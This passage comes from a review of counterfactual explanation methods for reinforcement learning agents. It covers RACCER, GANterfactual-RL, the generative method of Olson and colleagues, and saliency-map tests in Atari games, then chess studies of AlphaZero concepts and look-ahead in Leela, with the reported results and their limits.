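where Q(n, a) is the average value found so far after taking action a in state n, N(n) is the number of visits to n, and N(n, a) is the number of times the search has tried a there. The second term favours actions that the search has rarely tried, and C sets how strongly. At the end, RACCER discards every state in which the agent doesn't choose the foil and returns the one with the best score among the rest.

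Gajcin and Dusparic tested RACCER on two small games. In Stochastic GridWorld, the agent has to shoot a dragon on a 5 × 5 grid. Trees and walls can block its shot, and they may grow back after the agent chops them down. In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a grid to a goal, and its moves sometimes fail on ice. They compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL, a neural network that learns to turn a state in which the agent takes one action into a similar state in which it takes another.

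| Result for fully trained agents | GridWorld, RACCER | GridWorld, GANterfactual-RL | Frozen Lake, RACCER | Frozen Lake, GANterfactual-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returned a state | 75.4% | 100% | 80.75% | 100% |
| Agent chose the foil in that state | 100% | 58% | 100% | 46% |
| State was realistic | 100% | 76% | 100% | 100% |

RACCER's scores of 100% follow from its design, because it visits only states that the game can produce and keeps only those in which the agent chooses the foil. How often it finds no such state matters more. In GridWorld it found none in 123 of 500 cases, but in 80 of these a well-trained agent would never have chosen the foil, which leaves 43 real failures. In Frozen Lake, only 5 of 400 cases were real failures.

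They also ran a user study in GridWorld, with 58 people who saw states from GANterfactual-RL and 63 who saw states from RACCER. Participants studied ten of an agent's decisions, along with states in which it would have chopped or shot instead, and then predicted its actions in ten new states. The RACCER group was right 76.19% of the time and the GANterfactual-RL group 70.94% (p = 0.0185). All participants saw counterfactuals, so we can't tell whether either kind is better than no explanation.

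The participants did worse at recognising what the agents preferred, a task closer to finding out what drives an agent. Each saw two agents, one that avoided costly actions and one that finished as fast as possible, and had to choose the right agent for each aim. The RACCER group chose correctly 53.17% of the time and the other group 58.62%. The difference was not significant, and neither group did much better than guessing.

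Reachability can even hinder that aim. The corridor agent can only step left or right, so RACCER could never produce a state where the coin has moved, which is the edit that would show whether the agent goes to the coin or to the wall. More generally, searching forward through a game will not separate two features that always occur together in it. RACCER is better suited to showing someone how to reach a state where the agent would act differently.

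Gajcin and colleagues compared RACCER with two faster versions in the bike-sharing test, where the state had 38 features. Both replace the tree with an evolutionary search, which repeatedly recombines and mutates a population of 100 action sequences. One changes future actions and the other changes past ones.

| Method | Time per counterfactual | Share of features changed | Plausible states |
|---|---|---|---|
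| RACCER, tree search | 191.2 s | 31% | 100% |
| Evolutionary search, future actions | 34.8 s | 57% | 100% |
| Evolutionary search, past actions | 70.7 s | 59% | 100% |
| GANterfactual-RL | under 1 ms, after about 16 hours of training | 69% | 82% |

Including its training time, the generator takes less time than tree search after about 300 explanations. But none of these methods produced anything close to a minimal pair. Even tree search changed about 12 of the 38 features on average, because playing on for a few steps changes many features at once. An engineer would still have to find out which of the 12 made the agent act differently.

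Other searches change the agent's actions to find out what would have happened next. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists six works that compare an agent's sequence of actions with an altered one. One of them uses A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, to search over past actions. AIhub's *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a method that looks for small changes to a series of insulin doses or spacecraft thrusts that would have earned more reward. It found improvements in over 50–80% of test cases. These searches can reveal poor decisions, but finding a better dose doesn't show what the agent was responding to when it chose the original one.

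### Comparing the distances

To see how much the distance measures differ, suppose the corridor appears on a screen of 64 × 64 grey pixels. The coin and the agent are each 8 × 8 pixels and differ from the background by 200 brightness levels out of 255. We compare three changes to the original state.

| Change | Edits to listed features | Total pixel change | Steps of play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the coin to the other end | 1 | 25,600 | impossible |
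| Move the agent one square | 1 | 25,600 | 1 |
| Brighten the whole screen by one level | not on the list | 4,096 | impossible |

Pixel distance ranks the brightening as the smallest change, and few people would notice it. Counting steps of play allows only the agent's own move. The edit count treats moving the coin as a small change, as an engineer would want, but only because someone has listed the coin's position as a feature. If an agent responds to an unlisted feature, such as the brightness of one colour channel, a search over listed features won't find it.

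A search can also derive the distance from the environment, so that two states are close if actions have similar effects in both. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes that such distances exist for any environment of the usual kind, but they take a lot of computation and make it harder for users to understand why two states count as close. According to Gajcin and Dusparic, finding the shortest path of play between two states also takes too much computation in large environments, so a search would have to estimate it.

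### Measuring closeness with a language model

For text, counting changed words can be misleading. Translating a prompt into Spanish changes nearly every word but little of the meaning. An informal online proposal instead measures closeness by how well a language model predicts the edited text from the original. If x is the original text, x′ is the edited text and y′ is the new answer we hope to get, the search maximises

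log P(y′ | x′) + log P(x′ | x) − log P(x′).

The first term is high if the edited text makes the new answer likely. The other two together measure how much more predictable the edited text is given the original. Subtracting log P(x′) stops the search from favouring text that is easy to predict even without the original.

Suppose an edit renames a variable that appears 40 times in a program. The model might give the first new name a probability of 1 in 1,000 and, having seen it, give each later one a probability of about 0.99. The total surprise, in natural logarithms, is about 7.3. Forty unrelated changes, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, would total 276. The measure therefore counts the renaming as roughly one change, as a person would. It could also count edits as small when they follow patterns that a language model has learned but people have not noticed.

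The proposal includes a test on one passage by Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI. GPT-4 rewrote the passage in 25 versions in the style of another AI writer, Eliezer Yudkowsky. A smaller model, Llama 2, then scored them to find a version that it would attribute to Yudkowsky but that was still close to the original. The proposal reports that the selected texts revealed something about Yudkowsky's style, but it does not treat the result as strong evidence for the measure. The test also fixed the kind of edit in advance, so it chose among 25 candidates and did not search for an unknown cause.

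A commenter objected that nonsense could score well on the measure. If a word is equally improbable with and without the original, the last two terms cancel and the word is not penalized. The author replied that the test had given log P(x′) a smaller weight, which restores a penalty for improbable words. The commenter also doubted that the measure would find flaws beyond human understanding, since the edits that expose them would rarely appear in human writing. The author answered that an edit can begin with improbable words and still score well if the rest becomes predictable. They agreed that the search might never explore some useful edits.

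The author raised a limitation that matters more for separating causes. Some edits are more predictable together than alone. For instance, if an edit updates one technique in an old research paper, a language model may assign a higher probability to the text when other techniques are updated too. The measure may then favour an edit that changes all of them, leaving a reader unsure which one mattered. Similarly, a model trained only on text about corridors with the coin beside the wall might assign a higher probability to moving the coin and the wall together than to moving the coin alone.

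## What have generated pairs shown about agents that play video games?

Researchers have tested generated pairs mostly on agents that play simple games. Gajcin and colleagues chose bike-sharing partly to get beyond gridworlds and Atari games. The pairs are an alternative to an older kind of explanation, the saliency map, which shows which pixels matter to an agent's choice. One way to make a map is to blur each small patch of the screen in turn and measure how much the agent's output changes.

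Someone then has to interpret the map. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Maps sometimes highlight the area around a gap in the wall, called a tunnel, which looks like evidence that the agent has learned to aim for tunnels. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims about Atari agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Only three had further experimental evidence. Some were too vague to refute, such as a claim that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy.

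### Editing the game to test an explanation

Atrey and colleagues tested three explanations of this kind with Toybox, a set of rewritten Atari games that let an experimenter change the game's state directly. The game then draws the screen from the altered state, so the screen is one that the game could show.

For Breakout, the researchers reasoned that if the agent recognised tunnels, a tunnel should stay bright on the map wherever it was. They shifted the bricks sideways, and in a further test they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left. The tunnel became brighter when the bricks moved right and dimmer when they moved left, so its brightness depended on location. This counts against using the map as evidence that the agent aims at tunnels. The test doesn't rule out such aiming, because it compared maps and not where the agent sent the ball.

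The second test did measure how well the agent played. Amidar is a game like Pac-Man, and the maps often marked the displayed score as strongly as the player's own figure. Atrey and colleagues changed only the displayed score, by resetting it to zero every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, or making it count down from 3,000. Each change affected how much reward the agent collected, typically because it died early, yet the score stayed about as bright on the map as before. The map correctly marked the score as important, but the score's brightness was almost no guide to how much changing it would affect play.

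In the third test, they checked the impression that enemies in Amidar are brighter on the saliency map when they are close to the player. Over 1,000 frames, distance and brightness were almost unrelated, and moving the enemies closer or further away made no clear difference. They concluded that saliency maps can suggest hypotheses but can't confirm them. Researchers still use the maps, and *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) turns them into a measure of how an agent's attention changes during training.

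*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) gives a newer example from Pong. Agents learn to judge where the ball is from the computer opponent's paddle, which always moves towards the ball's height. Importance maps highlight the ball and both paddles, so a viewer would probably assume that the agent follows the ball. The team edited the game's memory so that the opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent. People would find this no harder, but agents play worse when the opponent is hidden or its behaviour changes. The team tested agents on about 30 such variations, most of them simplifications, across 17 games, and every type of agent scored significantly lower. They also had 128 people play 15 of the games with one variation each, and people adapted far better.

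### Drawing a screen for a different action

In these experiments, someone had to choose each edit. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) introduced the first method to generate edits automatically for agents that see a screen. It treats the agent as two networks. The first, A, compresses the screen s into a list of 256 numbers, z = A(s), and the second, π, turns z into a probability for each action. Searching directly over pixels had produced either unchanged screens or screens full of visual "snow", so Olson and colleagues searched over compressed states and trained further networks to draw the result.

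- An encoder, E, summarises the screen in 16 numbers. During training, another network tries to predict the agent's action from this summary, and the encoder learns to make that impossible. The summary should therefore keep only those parts of the scene that have no bearing on the action.
- A generator, G, draws a screen from the summary and the agent's action probabilities. It has to work out everything that does bear on the action from the probabilities.
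- A second encoder, E_w, and its decoder, D_w, translate z into another list of numbers, z_w, and back. Small steps in this new space are less likely to lead to unrealistic states.

To find an altered state for a target action a′, the search starts from the original z_w and uses gradient descent to minimise

‖z_w − E_w(A(s))‖² + log(1 − π(D_w(z_w), a′)).

The first term is the squared distance from the original compressed state. The second falls as the target action becomes more likely, from −0.11 at a probability of 10% to −2.3 at 90%. The decoder D_w then turns the result back into a compressed state, π computes the action probabilities for that state, and G draws a screen from these probabilities and the original summary.

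In Space Invaders, where a ship shoots at rows of approaching aliens, one altered screen was missing one alien and was meant to change the agent's action from "move left and shoot" to "move right". In Seaquest, a submarine game, an altered screen meant to make the agent turn round and fire had an enemy added on the left. Another Seaquest screen contained two submarines, which never happens in the game.

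The search makes the target action likely given the compressed state, but the method doesn't ensure that the agent would take that action if it saw the finished picture.

### Finding a planted flaw

Olson and colleagues first asked 30 people to rate Space Invaders screens from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real screens averaged 4.97, generated screens 4.00, and screens from a stripped-down version of the method 1.93.

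They then tested whether the pairs could expose a deliberate fault. They trained one agent normally and another with its own ship hidden from it. The two agents scored about the same, and people could not reliably tell them apart by watching them play. Sixty people who were not experts in machine learning watched a video of each agent, then tried to identify which one had a faulty sensor and whether it could not see the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers. The participants answered again after studying ten pairs per agent.

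Half of the participants saw generated screens as the altered states. The other half saw real screens, each chosen from 25 million recorded frames as the nearest one in which the agent took a different action.

| Altered screens shown | Found the flawed agent from videos | Found it after seeing pairs | Named the exact flaw after seeing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 57% | 90% | 60% |
| Nearest real | 63% | 47% | 17% |

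Nobody had named the exact flaw from the videos alone, and guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. The real screens may have confused people, although the fall from 63% to 47% was not statistically significant. The nearest real screen often differed from the original in many ways, such as having extra aliens or coming from a restarted game. In one case the ship had moved too, which hid the flaw. Screens with fewer changes were more useful, even when they were slightly blurry.

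The clue to the agent's flaw was that its ship never moved between the two situations in a generated pair. One such pair would mean little, since a normal agent may also change its action for reasons unrelated to its ship, so people had to notice the pattern across ten pairs. To help them, they were asked after each pair which objects the agent attended to, and then shown a tally of their answers. They also knew that there was a flaw and had only four to choose from, but 40% still did not name the right one.

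### Translating from one action to another

Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, simplified the problem by treating it as image translation. Existing networks could turn a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra while leaving the background unchanged. Huber and colleagues grouped screens by the action the agent chose, then trained a network to turn a screen from the "agent goes right" group into one from the "agent goes left" group.

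The generator, G, receives a screen s and a target action a′. Training penalises it in three ways:

- A second network can tell that the new screen is not a real one.
- The second network, which also learns to predict the agent's action from a screen, does not predict a′ for the new screen.
- Translating the new screen back to the original action a does not recover the original screen. The penalty is ‖s − G(G(s, a′), a)‖₁, the total difference in pixel values. It discourages changes that have nothing to do with the action.

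Generating these pairs requires only recorded screens and actions, not access to the agent's network. Agents repeat themselves and use some actions much more than others, so the recordings need some preparation. For one Pac-Man agent, removing duplicate screens and balancing the actions raised the share of altered screens that produced the target action from 45% to 59%.

Huber and colleagues compared their method, GANterfactual-RL, with Olson's on three Pac-Man agents and the two Space Invaders agents from the earlier study. In each cell below, the first figure is for GANterfactual-RL and the second is for Olson's method.

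| Agent | Agent took the target action | Pixel values left unchanged | Seconds per screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, rewarded most for blue ghosts | 59% / 28% | 73% / 33% | 0.011 / 0.085 |
| Pac-Man, rewarded for power pills | 49% / 20% | 70% / 32% | 0.011 / 0.566 |
| Pac-Man, rewarded for avoiding ghosts | 46% / 20% | 45% / 32% | 0.013 / 0.020 |
| Space Invaders, normal | 70% / 18% | 97% / 89% | 0.011 / 6.180 |
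| Space Invaders, cannot see its ship | 53% / 17% | 96% / 94% | 0.011 / 0.020 |

Olson's method did little better than chance, which would produce the target action 20% of the time in Pac-Man, with its five actions, and 17% of the time in Space Invaders, with its six. The test may have put both methods at a disadvantage. These agents normally receive the last four frames, which show how things are moving, but the test gave them the same generated frame four times. GANterfactual-RL still failed to produce the target action in 30–54% of cases, so anyone using it would need to run the agent on each altered screen and discard the failures.

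Olson's pairs helped people to find the flawed agent even though so few of them worked. Huber and colleagues suggest that this is because the method is good at leaving alone whatever doesn't affect the action, so an object that the agent can't see stays put whether or not the finished picture changes the agent's choice. In the example screens they publish, both methods sometimes move the ship for the normal agent but never for the flawed one. They did not test whether their own pairs help users to find this flaw.

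It is easier to see what an agent ignores than how it uses what it responds to. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* reproduces an example in which an agent moves Ms Pac-Man right, along with generated screens meant to show when it would move her left. Ms Pac-Man is missing from the screen generated by Olson's method, while GANterfactual-RL places her, partly visible, on the left of the maze.

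### Recognising a strategy

Huber and colleagues had given the three Pac-Man agents different strategies by rewarding them for different things, so they knew the right answers for a harder user study. Participants saw five important moments from each agent's play and picked the objects that mattered most to its strategy. They scored one point per agent if they picked the right object and no wrong ones. Picking Pac-Man himself did not affect the score.

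People who saw no altered screens scored 0.80 out of 3 on average, compared with 1.18 for those who saw screens from Olson's method and 1.65 for those who saw screens from GANterfactual-RL. The GANterfactual-RL group's lead over both other groups was statistically significant. Huber and colleagues had expected Olson's pairs to mislead people, but found no sign of this.

The measured gain may be too large. The GANterfactual-RL study recruited 30 people per group and excluded some for reasons such as never looking at the altered screens, which could not apply to the group that was shown none. This left 23 people in the GANterfactual-RL group and 30 in the group without pairs, so the participants who remained in the GANterfactual-RL group may have been more careful on average.

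Participants then chose which agent should play for them, either to score as many points as possible or to survive as long as possible. Neither kind of pair improved their choices. The agent that avoided ghosts survived for about 6,490 steps and scored 944, while the one that hunted blue ghosts lasted 708 steps and scored 2,036, although people often assume that an agent that survives longer will also score more. Someone could identify what each agent was trying to do and still choose the wrong one, because the choice also requires knowledge of the game.

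The participants did not enjoy the explanations much either. Those who saw Olson's screens were less satisfied than those who saw none, and some people in both groups complained about visual errors.

### Changing what the agent expects

An edit may matter to an agent without changing its next action. Yeh, Sequeira and colleagues (2022), in *Outcome-Guided Counterfactuals for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore searched for edits that change one of three other quantities:

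- Value is the future reward that the agent expects.
- Confidence is how strongly the agent favours some actions over others.
- Riskiness is the gap between the best and worst expected results of its available actions.

A network learns to compress game states so that it can both rebuild the state and predict quantities such as value from the compressed version. The search then follows the slope of a predicted quantity until that quantity has changed enough, with an adjustment at each step to keep the state plausible. In one example from the strategy game StarCraft II, adding a target for the agent to capture raised the predicted value.

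In StarCraft II, the search reached the desired change in 97% of cases. The altered states had an average difference score of 83 from the originals, against 1,746 for the nearest suitable real states, but they were less plausible than the real states. Training the network to rebuild states and predict outcomes at the same time helped. A version that learned to rebuild states first and predict outcomes later succeeded in only 81% of cases and produced 107 clearly anomalous scenes instead of 46. These success rates are weaker evidence than the flips that Huber and colleagues measured, because they come from the trained predictor and not from running the agent on the altered states. Yeh and colleagues did not test whether the pairs help people.

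When a game stores its state as a list of objects, researchers can edit the list exactly instead of generating pictures. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, did this in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft where an agent can mine a diamond only if it has an iron pickaxe. They made four versions of each game state: one with a diamond and an iron pickaxe, one with only the diamond, one with only the pickaxe, and one with neither. They left out states where the agent had the materials to make a pickaxe, since a diamond would be useful there even if the agent didn't have a pickaxe yet. The agent's network gave the highest value to the version with both items in 95.6% of cases, compared with the 25% expected from a random ranking.

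Naderi and colleagues also swapped the inventories of early and late moments in the game. In 89.1% of cases, the late inventory lowered the agent's expected reward at both moments. Because the agent has no memory, they conclude that it uses its possessions to judge how much reward is left to collect. Exact edits make such tests much cleaner than generated images do. However, the researchers chose the edits themselves, and they measured the agent's expected reward, not its actions.

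### Newer generators and the problem of checking them

By 2025, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* had found only five methods that explain an agent's choice with altered states. They include the methods of Olson and Huber, as well as *SAFE-RL* (Samadi, Koufos and colleagues, 2024), which uses a saliency map to focus the generator's changes on the pixels that seem to matter most. This should prevent needless changes elsewhere, but if the map misses something important, the generator is less likely to edit it.

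Newer image generators may make image quality less of an obstacle. *Look Back* (2026) uses one such generator, a diffusion model, to predict how a moment in Chrome's dinosaur game would have continued after a different action, with the same random obstacles. The method is meant for training agents, and it changes the action to see what follows. Explaining an agent's choice would instead require changing the scene to see what the agent does.

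Better pictures still don't show whether an explanation is correct. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) argue in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* that checking an explanation requires a system whose workings we already know. They rebuilt the Atari console in software that matches a standard emulator exactly on 64 games and allows gradient calculations through every step. Researchers can use it to test explanation methods on a complex machine that they fully understand. But they fully understand only the console, and an agent that learns to play on it would be as opaque as before.

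In studies of agents, researchers have usually introduced the cause of the behavior themselves. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, trained agents to make coffee from odd ingredients in a version of Crafter, always on the same map. They then changed the map so that the agents failed or wasted time. To explain a failure, they trained a network on the agent's experience in reverse order to generate the scene that should have come before the correct action. A viewer could compare this picture with the actual scene.

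Seventy people tried to work out what had changed, choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it. All of them saw a video and four snapshots, and 37 also saw the generated pictures.

| What the researchers changed | Correct with generated pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Moved an essential object | 86% | 33% |
| Removed an essential object | 84% | 42% |
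| Blocked access to an essential object | 62% | 27% |
| Removed a non-essential object | 27% | 3% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

The improvement is large, but the agents were unusually easy to explain. Because each was trained on only one map, the generated picture could show what that map normally looked like. An agent trained on many maps would have no single layout to compare with. The last of the four changes is the closest to CoinRun, because the agent depended on something its task did not require. Even with the pictures, nearly three-quarters of people failed to identify it.

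## What have searches in chess shown?

Chess positions are much easier to edit than game screens. A program can move one pawn without changing anything else, and strong chess programs, called engines, can check which move is best. The best engines choose their moves with neural networks, so nobody wrote down the reasons for those moves.

Researchers have used search in chess in two ways. Some compared the continuation an engine chose during its search before each move with the ones it rejected. Others searched for a small edit to the board that spoils the best move without making an obvious difference. Only the board edits produce strict counterfactual pairs, because the chosen and rejected continuations start from the same position.

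### The line AlphaZero chose and the lines it rejected

AlphaZero, an engine from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a tree search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations. A rollout is one sequence of future positions that the search plays through.

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) used these rollouts to look for chess ideas that AlphaZero uses and people do not. For each position, it paired the rollout AlphaZero favoured with another from the same tree that had a lower estimated value or fewer visits. The rejected rollout serves as the foil, and nobody has to invent it because AlphaZero's search has already explored it.

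The team ran the network on every position in both rollouts and recorded the activations at one layer. If z⁺ₜ stands for the activations at step t of the chosen rollout and z⁻ₜ for those at the same step of the rejected one, the aim is to find the vector v that

minimises ‖v‖₁, subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every step t up to T.

The vector v has one number for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its number and adding up the results gives v·z, a score for how strongly a position shows the supposed concept. The chosen line must score at least as high as the rejected line at every step. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in v. Keeping this sum small pushes most of the numbers to zero, so the concept depends on as few activations as possible.

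Suppose a layer had only three activations and each rollout had two steps.

| Step | Chosen line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1, 5) | (1, 1, 6) | (2, 0, −1) |
| 2 | (4, 2, 5) | (2, 3, 4) | (2, −1, 1) |

Only the first activation is higher in the chosen line at both steps. A vector of zeros would satisfy the inequalities as written, so a working version must require a minimum gap between the two scores. If the gap is 1, the smallest vector is (0.5, 0, 0), which gives no weight to the second and third activations.

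Schut and colleagues distinguish three reasons why AlphaZero might favour a line:

- The line increases something useful, such as the activity of its pieces.
- The line avoids an increase in something harmful, such as the loss of a piece. For these cases, the team reverses the inequality.
- The two lines are about equally good and the choice between them is arbitrary. The team excludes these cases by ignoring pairs of rollouts with similar values and visit counts.

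The chosen and rejected lines are far from a minimal pair. In one position, most players would capture on h5 with a rook to continue attacking the enemy king. AlphaZero instead moved its queen to c1 so that it could regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. A few moves later, the two lines would differ in where many pieces stand and which side of the board White is playing on. Schut and colleagues make the vector as small as possible, but they do nothing to make the two lines similar. A vector that uses few activations may still mix several chess features, because one activation can respond to more than one of them.

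The lines also leave many possible vectors to choose from. One of the layers they studied has 16,384 activations. To narrow the choice, they added rejected lines that branch off from the chosen line at later points, up to five steps before its end. A ten-step line would then give at most about 50 inequalities, far too few to determine 16,384 numbers, so the choice of vector depends mostly on the preference for a small one.

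This calculation also doesn't test whether the concept causes AlphaZero's choice, because something that merely accompanies good lines could satisfy the same inequalities. Evidence that a vector means anything has to come from later tests.

### Filtering the concepts

Schut and colleagues began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. The versions differed by 75 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, so the stronger one would score about 61% on average against the other. AlphaZero probably learned the ideas behind these differences late in training.

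They then tested whether they could teach each concept to another network. They looked for further positions where the same vector separated the chosen line from a rejected one, and used these as examples of the concept. The student network was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of the examples. They trained it on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. Choosing students this way eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

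Students learned the remaining concepts faster from these examples than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. They trained for 50 passes through a small set of examples, while AlphaZero's ordinary training would have needed 10,000 to 250,000 iterations to reach the same level. But students taught with the examples also improved more on random positions, so part of what they learned was probably not specific to the concept.

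The last filter was for novelty. The team tried to reconstruct each vector from patterns of activation in AlphaZero's games, and then from the same number of patterns in games between human grandmasters. They kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games gave the better reconstruction no matter how many were used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Of every 10,000 original candidates, about 240 passed the teaching stage and 175 also passed the novelty filter.

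"Novel" here means that a vector fits AlphaZero's games better than human games. It doesn't mean that nobody has had the idea before, and the researchers acknowledge that a novel concept may be closely related to familiar ones. They also found it hard to say exactly what the examples of a concept had in common.

### Teaching four grandmasters

The researchers then tried to teach 13 of the concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines in those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

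| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 25% correct to 47%. Results improved for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two.

All four grandmasters studied AlphaZero's solutions, so there was no control group to show how much they would have improved without doing so. They may have learned to look for strange moves in general rather than learning the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they argue that players at this level already look for unusual ideas. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions, as some of the student networks did. The researchers describe the study as a proof of concept.

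The grandmasters never saw a name or description of any concept. They had to work out what the puzzles had in common, as people had to do with the pairs of Space Invaders screens that Olson and colleagues generated.

One puzzle contains an almost minimal contrast. A grandmaster moved a bishop directly to e3. AlphaZero moved it to g5 first, Black attacked it by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop then retreated to e3. Both routes lead to the same position with Black to move, except that in AlphaZero's line the pawn is on h6 instead of h7, which weakens the protection around Black's king. White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position, but would be losing after that exchange if the pawn were still on h7.

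The pawn's position explains why AlphaZero played the bishop to g5 rather than e3. This explanation has the form that Gijsbers recommends, since it contrasts a pawn on h6 with a pawn on h7. However, the researchers found it by analysing the moves. Their search had returned only a vector and a set of positions.

### Searching for an edit that spoils the best move

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) automated the search for pairs of chess positions that differ only slightly. They studied the network from Leela Chess Zero, an engine similar to AlphaZero, with the engine's tree search switched off. The network takes a single position as input and gives a probability for every legal move. A similar network has reached a rating of over 2,600 on the chess site Lichess without search, far above most amateurs.

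The aim was to find out whether the network chooses good moves by working out future moves internally or by recognising patterns on the current board that usually call for a certain move. Both explanations predict good moves, so we can't tell which is right from its playing strength.

The team used Lichess puzzles in which only one move wins. They discarded puzzles that Leela, which has 109 million learned numbers, failed to solve. They also discarded puzzles that a much weaker network with 390,000 learned numbers could solve, since those probably didn't require looking ahead. About 22,500 of 900,000 puzzles remained. The team counts each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the first player's second turn.

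Leela normally also reads earlier positions from the game, so the researchers would have had to edit the game's history as well as the board. They avoided this by retraining the network to use only the current position, which did not make it weaker.

For each puzzle, they then searched for an altered board as follows:

1. Generate every board that differs from the original by one edit. The permitted edits are adding a pawn, removing a pawn, and moving any other piece to an empty square. Discard illegal positions.
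2. Keep the boards on which Leela gives the original best move a probability below 10%.
3. Discard boards on which the weak network also rates that move clearly lower. The limit is a fall of 0.2 in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which would take a probability of 10% down to 8.3%.
4. Discard boards that Leela rates as much better for the player to move.
5. From the remaining boards, choose the one that changes the weak network's move probabilities least.

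A board with 12 pawns and 8 other pieces has 44 empty squares. There are up to 88 ways to add a pawn, 12 ways to remove one and 352 ways to move another piece. That makes at most 452 edits before removing the illegal ones, few enough for the search to try them all. The search does not combine edits, but Jenner and colleagues almost always found a suitable board with a single edit.

The fourth step removes a misleading kind of flip. If an edit puts the opponent's queen where it can be captured, Leela will probably switch to capturing it. The original move is no longer best, but the edit hasn't affected why it was good.

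The weak network is the most original part of the method. Suppose the best move puts a knight on a certain square, and an edit adds an enemy pawn that attacks that square. The knight move is now worse, but a network could detect the problem without considering any later moves. The weak network would probably rate the move lower too, so the search would reject the edit. The search keeps edits that affect Leela but hardly affect the weak network.

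In the notation used earlier, the last step looks for the altered state s′ that

minimises D(π_weak(s), π_weak(s′)), subject to π(a* | s′) < 0.1 and the other filters.

Here a* is the original best move, and D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. An edit therefore counts as small if it has little effect on a simpler agent, so moving a rook across the board could count as a smaller edit than moving it one square.

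In one example, White moves a knight to g6, Black captures it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The search chose an edit on h6. The rook attacks along that column, so a piece on h6 presumably blocks the checkmate. The edit makes no obvious difference to the knight's move, which fails only because of what happens two moves later.

The filter removes only the surface cues that affect this weak network, so it does not guarantee that Leela calculates. A larger network could recognise more complicated patterns without working through the moves in order. Jenner and colleagues claim only that the filter makes the pairs more likely to involve looking ahead. To support that explanation, they had to find out what the edits changed inside Leela.

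### Where the edit takes effect

Leela has a separate set of activations for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues used activation patching to copy these activations from the altered board into the original, one square and one layer at a time, and measured how much each change lowered the log odds of the correct move.

In early layers, the edited square matters most, as expected, since it is the only difference between the boards. In late layers, the square where the first move lands matters most, because the network computes each move's probability partly from the activations on the move's destination square.

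In the middle layers, the square where the third move lands becomes unusually important. In the example, this is h4, which the edit did not touch. At layer 10, replacing the activations for the third move's destination lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the other 61 squares, excluding the edited square and the first move's destination, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

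This suggests that Leela uses information about the third move to choose the first. One route the information seems to take is through an attention head, a part of the network that passes information between squares. This head often linked the third move's destination to the first move's. Removing this link lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. It had a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 links together.

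Other heads follow the moves of a particular piece, such as a knight or a rook. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, the team stopped these heads from passing on information about what the piece could do after that move. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles.

Finally, they trained a probe, a small program that learns to read information from a network's activations. It predicted where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of Leela with random numbers in place of the learned ones. This result shows that the information is present, while the evidence that Leela uses it comes from the patching and the removed links.

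The choice of puzzles limits how widely the result applies. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the first two moves landed on the same square, compared with 47% in the original collection. Jenner and colleagues attribute this to sacrifices, in which a player gives up a piece and the opponent captures it. Sacrifices may be especially hard for the weak network, so removing the puzzles it could solve would have left a higher share of them. The evidence for looking ahead was weaker in puzzles where the first two moves landed on different squares. The study therefore provides little evidence of how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions.

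### Longer lines and competing lines

Cruz (2025) extended these experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, the player's third and fourth turns, in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves landed on the same square, because Leela seemed to process these groups differently.

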